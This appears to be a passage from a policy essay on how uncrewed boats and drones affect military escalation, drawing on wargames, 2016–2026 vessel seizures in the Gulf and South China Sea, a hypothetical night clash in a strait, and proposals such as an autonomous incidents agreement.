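Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, argues that leaders have less reason to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of people. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

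All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly the three with a dead crew is one in 35. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small study. The discussions also differed in tone. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off".

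Lin-Greenberg asked 158 American military officers to choose among five responses to the loss of an aircraft, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they preferred milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot had survived. Two real cases fit this finding. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015 but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack.

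The games do not rule out escalation. One drone team planned to escort later flights with fighter jets, which would put pilots at risk again, and threatened to strike if there was another attack. Three of the four drone teams worried about appearing weak. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, and he reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. He expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

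Incidents that are each less likely to escalate can still raise the overall risk if they happen more often. If there were ten incidents a year, each with a 4% chance of leading to wider fighting, an average of 0.4 a year would do so. If removing the crews halved that chance but tripled the number of incidents, the average would rise to 0.6.

Supporters of uncrewed vessels also argue that better surveillance prevents mistakes. Lin-Greenberg summarises a theory that drones discourage attacks by revealing a rival's preparations early, which removes the advantage of surprise. A camera over the Gulf of Tonkin might well have shown that there were no torpedo boats. But more sensors also detect more harmless boats that look suspicious, so the benefit depends on what people do with the extra information.

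RAND's wargame is the main evidence that speed is dangerous. In its summary, RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. But these lessons come from one exploratory game, with no parallel game in which people made every decision. The game can therefore show how speed might cause escalation, but not how much more escalation it causes.

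CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games from early 2023 in which the organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy. They mostly combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools, as governments do now. The result counts against the idea that merely facing an AI-equipped rival makes leaders reckless, but the games did not test what happens when software acts before leaders can decide.

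Newer research compares people with AI advisers. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national security experts and language models play through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but chose some different actions, and the results varied with the model and the instructions. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and a language model that recommends strategy is very different from a classifier that labels boats. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and run controlled games before drawing conclusions from them.

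#### From aircraft to boats

The aircraft results probably apply best to a small, unarmed surveillance boat that an enemy sinks quickly in peacetime. A captured boat is harder to ignore, because it can stay afloat for hours while both sides send crewed ships to claim it. The vessel's cost and secrecy also matter. Lin-Greenberg's players regarded the Predator as mostly disposable, but one officer said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending special forces or bombing the wreck. A ship the size of Seahawk might be similarly sensitive.

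An explosive boat differs even more from the Predator in the game. If one approaches a destroyer, the crew may die within minutes, so the captain has to decide whether to fire long before anyone considers how the boat's owner will react. The players in the games were also American military players, and they faced a written scenario rather than an opposing team. A government whose few uncrewed boats guard its only major port might respond much more strongly to losing a boat.

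### Seizures of uncrewed vessels

Several countries have lost uncrewed vessels to rivals without a wider conflict, but most of the clear cases happened in peacetime.

| Date | Incident | Immediate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | A Chinese navy ship takes an American underwater glider off the Philippines | China returns it after five days |
| August 2022 | An Iranian ship tows away a Saildrone in the Gulf | Iran releases it under pressure from the US Navy |
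| September 2022 | An Iranian frigate lifts two Saildrones out of the Red Sea | Iran returns them the next day |
| 8 September 2026 | Iran displays an American underwater drone captured after a malfunction | The United States confirms the loss and plays down its importance |
| 10 September 2026 | Iran claims to have hit a Saildrone | CENTCOM later says all its surface drones are accounted for |
| 14 September 2026 | Two small boats try to take a Saildrone | American missiles destroy both boats |
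| 29 November and 3 December 2026 | American forces destroy two Iranian sea drones that CENTCOM says were trying to lay mines | Iran warns ships to follow its rules in the strait |
| 5 December 2026 | Iran claims to have captured an American uncrewed surface vessel | Iran promises no return in its initial statement |

In 2016 the American survey ship *Bowditch* was collecting its underwater gliders when a Chinese crew took one. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship left with it. The United States called the glider its sovereign property, and China said it had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping. Because no one was captured or killed, both governments could treat the incident as a dispute over equipment.

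Iran's seizures in 2022 ended even faster, but they brought crewed ships close together. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* reports that American forces had to press Iran to return the Saildrones both times. A sailor on either side could have opened fire during those encounters, so the quick returns don't mean the danger was small.

#### The 2026 war

Most of the escalation between the United States and Iran would probably have happened without uncrewed boats. AzerNEWS's *Iran Says It Seized US Unmanned Surface Vessel in Strait of Hormuz* reports that American strikes resumed on 8 July after an attack on a commercial ship in the strait. Breaking Defense reported that President Trump had declared the ceasefire over by 10 July. Two days later the uncrewed Corsairs struck a pier at Bandar Abbas, but aircraft or missiles could have hit the same target.

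The fight on 14 September differed because it was over an uncrewed boat. The Tribune's *US destroys two Iranian boats after bid to seize drone near Hormuz* cites an American official who said an aerial drone fired two missiles at the boats and killed most of the people aboard. The official said they belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force that carried out many of these seizures. Iranian media called the vessels fishing boats, and a provincial official said fishermen were missing.

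If the people on the two small Iranian boats were fishermen trying to salvage what looked like an abandoned boat, American forces attacked the wrong vessels. If they were IRGC members, American forces killed them to keep an uncrewed craft. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the US military describes the craft's technology as commercially available and not sensitive. Either way, the case is a serious exception to the idea that governments respond mildly when only a machine is at stake.

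In 2022, Iran tried to take the same make of vessel, but the two countries were not at war, and the United States sent ships and demanded it back. The comparison suggests that being at war affected the response more than the absence of a crew did. Wargames about a single incident in peacetime may therefore underestimate the force a government will use once fighting has begun.

The IRGC's claim of 10 September is hard to assess. Anews' *Iran claims it struck US unmanned surveillance vessel in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) identifies the boat as hull number 5838, but notes that the IRGC did not give the time of the strike, the weapon used or the extent of the damage. CENTCOM's later statement that its surface drones were "fully accounted for" doesn't rule out damage.

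In late autumn, both sides acted against each other's empty vessels. Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026) reports the two American attacks on Iranian sea drones. The suspected mines explain the use of force better than the absence of a crew does, since mines in the strait would endanger every ship. Ravid's *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat* (2026) had reported an American strike on Iran for the same reason on 30 August. Because the boats were empty, the United States may have been able to stop the later attempts without killing a crew.

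Two days after the second attack, the IRGC said its navy had "trapped and captured" an American surface drone, according to *IRGC Navy says trapped and captured US sea drone* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. If the claim is true, the capture may have been a response in kind. Such exchanges fit Lin-Greenberg's idea that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", quoted in MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. They let a government act forcefully without killing anyone, but each exchange also brings armed forces into contact again.

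### Two patrols in a strait

Suppose two countries that are not at war patrol a crowded strait at night. The northern navy has a corvette, a small warship, and the southern navy has a frigate. Each ship has uncrewed boats. The ships are almost stationary, eight nautical miles apart. The northern software warns of any boat approaching the corvette fast and automatically sends armed boats to meet it. The southern software warns of several boats approaching the frigate together. For simplicity, all the boats move along the line between the two ships.

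| Time | What happens | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | An unarmed southern boat, five miles from the corvette, turns towards it at 25 knots to go round fishing nets | A message that the boat is avoiding nets |
| 21:01 | The northern software warns of a possible attack in 11 minutes | A camera picture of the nets |
| 21:02 | The software sends two armed boats towards the southern boat, and so towards the frigate, at 30 knots | **Delay:** keep the boats beside the corvette until 21:05 |
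| 21:03 | The southern software warns that two boats will reach the frigate in 15 minutes | **Call:** the frigate asks the corvette what its boats are doing |
| 21:04 | The frigate aims its fire-control radar, which guides weapons, at the boats. The corvette's captain asks headquarters for permission to fire | Track the boats with ordinary radar |
| 21:05 | The southern boat passes the nets and turns back towards the frigate. The northern boats follow it | Recall the northern boats |
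| 21:14 | The northern boats come within two miles of the frigate, which sinks one. The other returns fire automatically and kills two sailors | **Weapons limit:** lock the boats' guns until a person approves |
| 21:16 | Headquarters tells the corvette not to fire | Too late for the two sailors |

Neither program malfunctions. A boat really is approaching the corvette at 25 knots, and two armed boats are approaching the frigate. The trouble starts because the northern navy's defensive move meets the southern software's definition of an attack, so each crew can honestly believe the other acted first.

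A three-minute delay at 21:02 would prevent the clash, because the southern boat would turn away before the northern boats left. If the attack were real, the delay would do fairly little harm, since the northern boats would meet the attacker about 1.6 miles from the corvette instead of 2.3. But a 35-knot boat first seen at three miles would reach the corvette in about five minutes, and the same delay would use more than half of that time. Commanders therefore need a delay that varies with the time available.

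The call could work any time before 21:14, provided the northern boats obey a recall order. The frigate's officer must also be able to explain why the southern boat turned. If the display shows only "rerouting", the officer has nothing useful to tell the corvette's crew. A call to headquarters is too slow here, so the two captains need to speak directly by radio.

The weapons limit, which locks the guns, prevents the deaths but not the loss of the first boat. The northern government has then lost a machine, as Lin-Greenberg's drone teams had. If the guns aren't locked, two southern sailors die, and their government faces a decision much more like the one in which every team chose to strike.

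### Agreements, hotlines and markings

Existing agreements between navies address much of the dangerous behaviour in this example, but their definitions mostly assume that ships have crews.

| Measure | Who takes part | Does it cover vessels without crews? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | The United States and Russia | Not as warships; perhaps as naval auxiliaries |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Navies of the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China | Not clearly; perhaps as naval auxiliaries |
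| Hotlines | Governments or commanders that have set one up | Yes, callers can discuss any vessel |
| Marking of uncrewed vessels | No general agreement | Yes, if states adopted it |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Nobody yet, as it is only a proposal | Yes, that is its purpose |

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreement after years of collisions and mock attacks between their ships. It requires ships to stay clear of one another and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss incidents, which let officers settle complaints without involving their leaders. The agreement is binding, but it defines a warship as having a crew and an aircraft as "manned".

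In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement also covers naval auxiliaries, and its definition of them does not mention a crew, so a state could argue that an uncrewed survey boat is covered. It would be better to settle this before an accident happens.

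The 2014 code gives navies standard radio phrases and advises captains not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at ships they meet, which would have helped at 21:04. But it is voluntary, it does not cover coast guards, and Iran was not among the navies that adopted it. It also relies on a captain's judgement, so navies would have to turn its advice into rules for software, such as a minimum distance from foreign warships.

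A hotline can help contain a clash only if both sides are willing to talk. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though nobody had been aboard. By contrast, calls between the American and Iranian foreign ministers helped to free ten American sailors within a day after Iran captured their patrol boats in January 2016. That case also shows that capturing a crew need not lead to fighting if leaders on both sides want to avoid it. Leaders can use a hotline to stop a second clash, but the first clash in the strait happens within 14 minutes, which leaves little time for a call.

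The collision regulations provide no light or shape to show that a vessel has no crew, so a captain who gets no reply by radio can't tell whether the crew is hostile or absent. A mark for uncrewed vessels would explain the silence, but a rival would also know that nobody would die if it seized the boat. The mark could also endanger people if a navy used it to disguise crewed boats. A more useful mark would show who owns the vessel and give a radio channel on which a person will answer.

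In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, which would adapt the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous vessels and aircraft and set rules for how they behave near other forces. Inspectors couldn't easily verify compliance by reading the software, since a navy could replace it the next day. But other ships could record whether a boat kept its distance, and the navies could review breaches at a yearly meeting.

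Negotiations could take years, so Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, suggests that the United States adopt rules without waiting for China. He sets out possible measures in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS and the Hoover Institution gathered experts to play out a future crisis in the South China Sea, in which an American carrier group supported the Philippines and the United States and China both had large numbers of uncrewed craft. The experts concluded that unilateral rules would be worthwhile even if China rejected or broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

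Shugart argues that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vessels to behave safely anyway, and that predictable American boats would remove one source of confusion. The exercise supports this with expert opinion, but it did not measure whether accidents fell. Rivals could also exploit published rules. If American boats always turned away at 500 metres, for example, a Chinese captain could push them out of a channel by sailing towards them. Navies could limit this risk by publishing the rules that prevent surprises, such as a ban on automatic fire at crewed ships, while keeping secret the exact distances at which their boats turn away.
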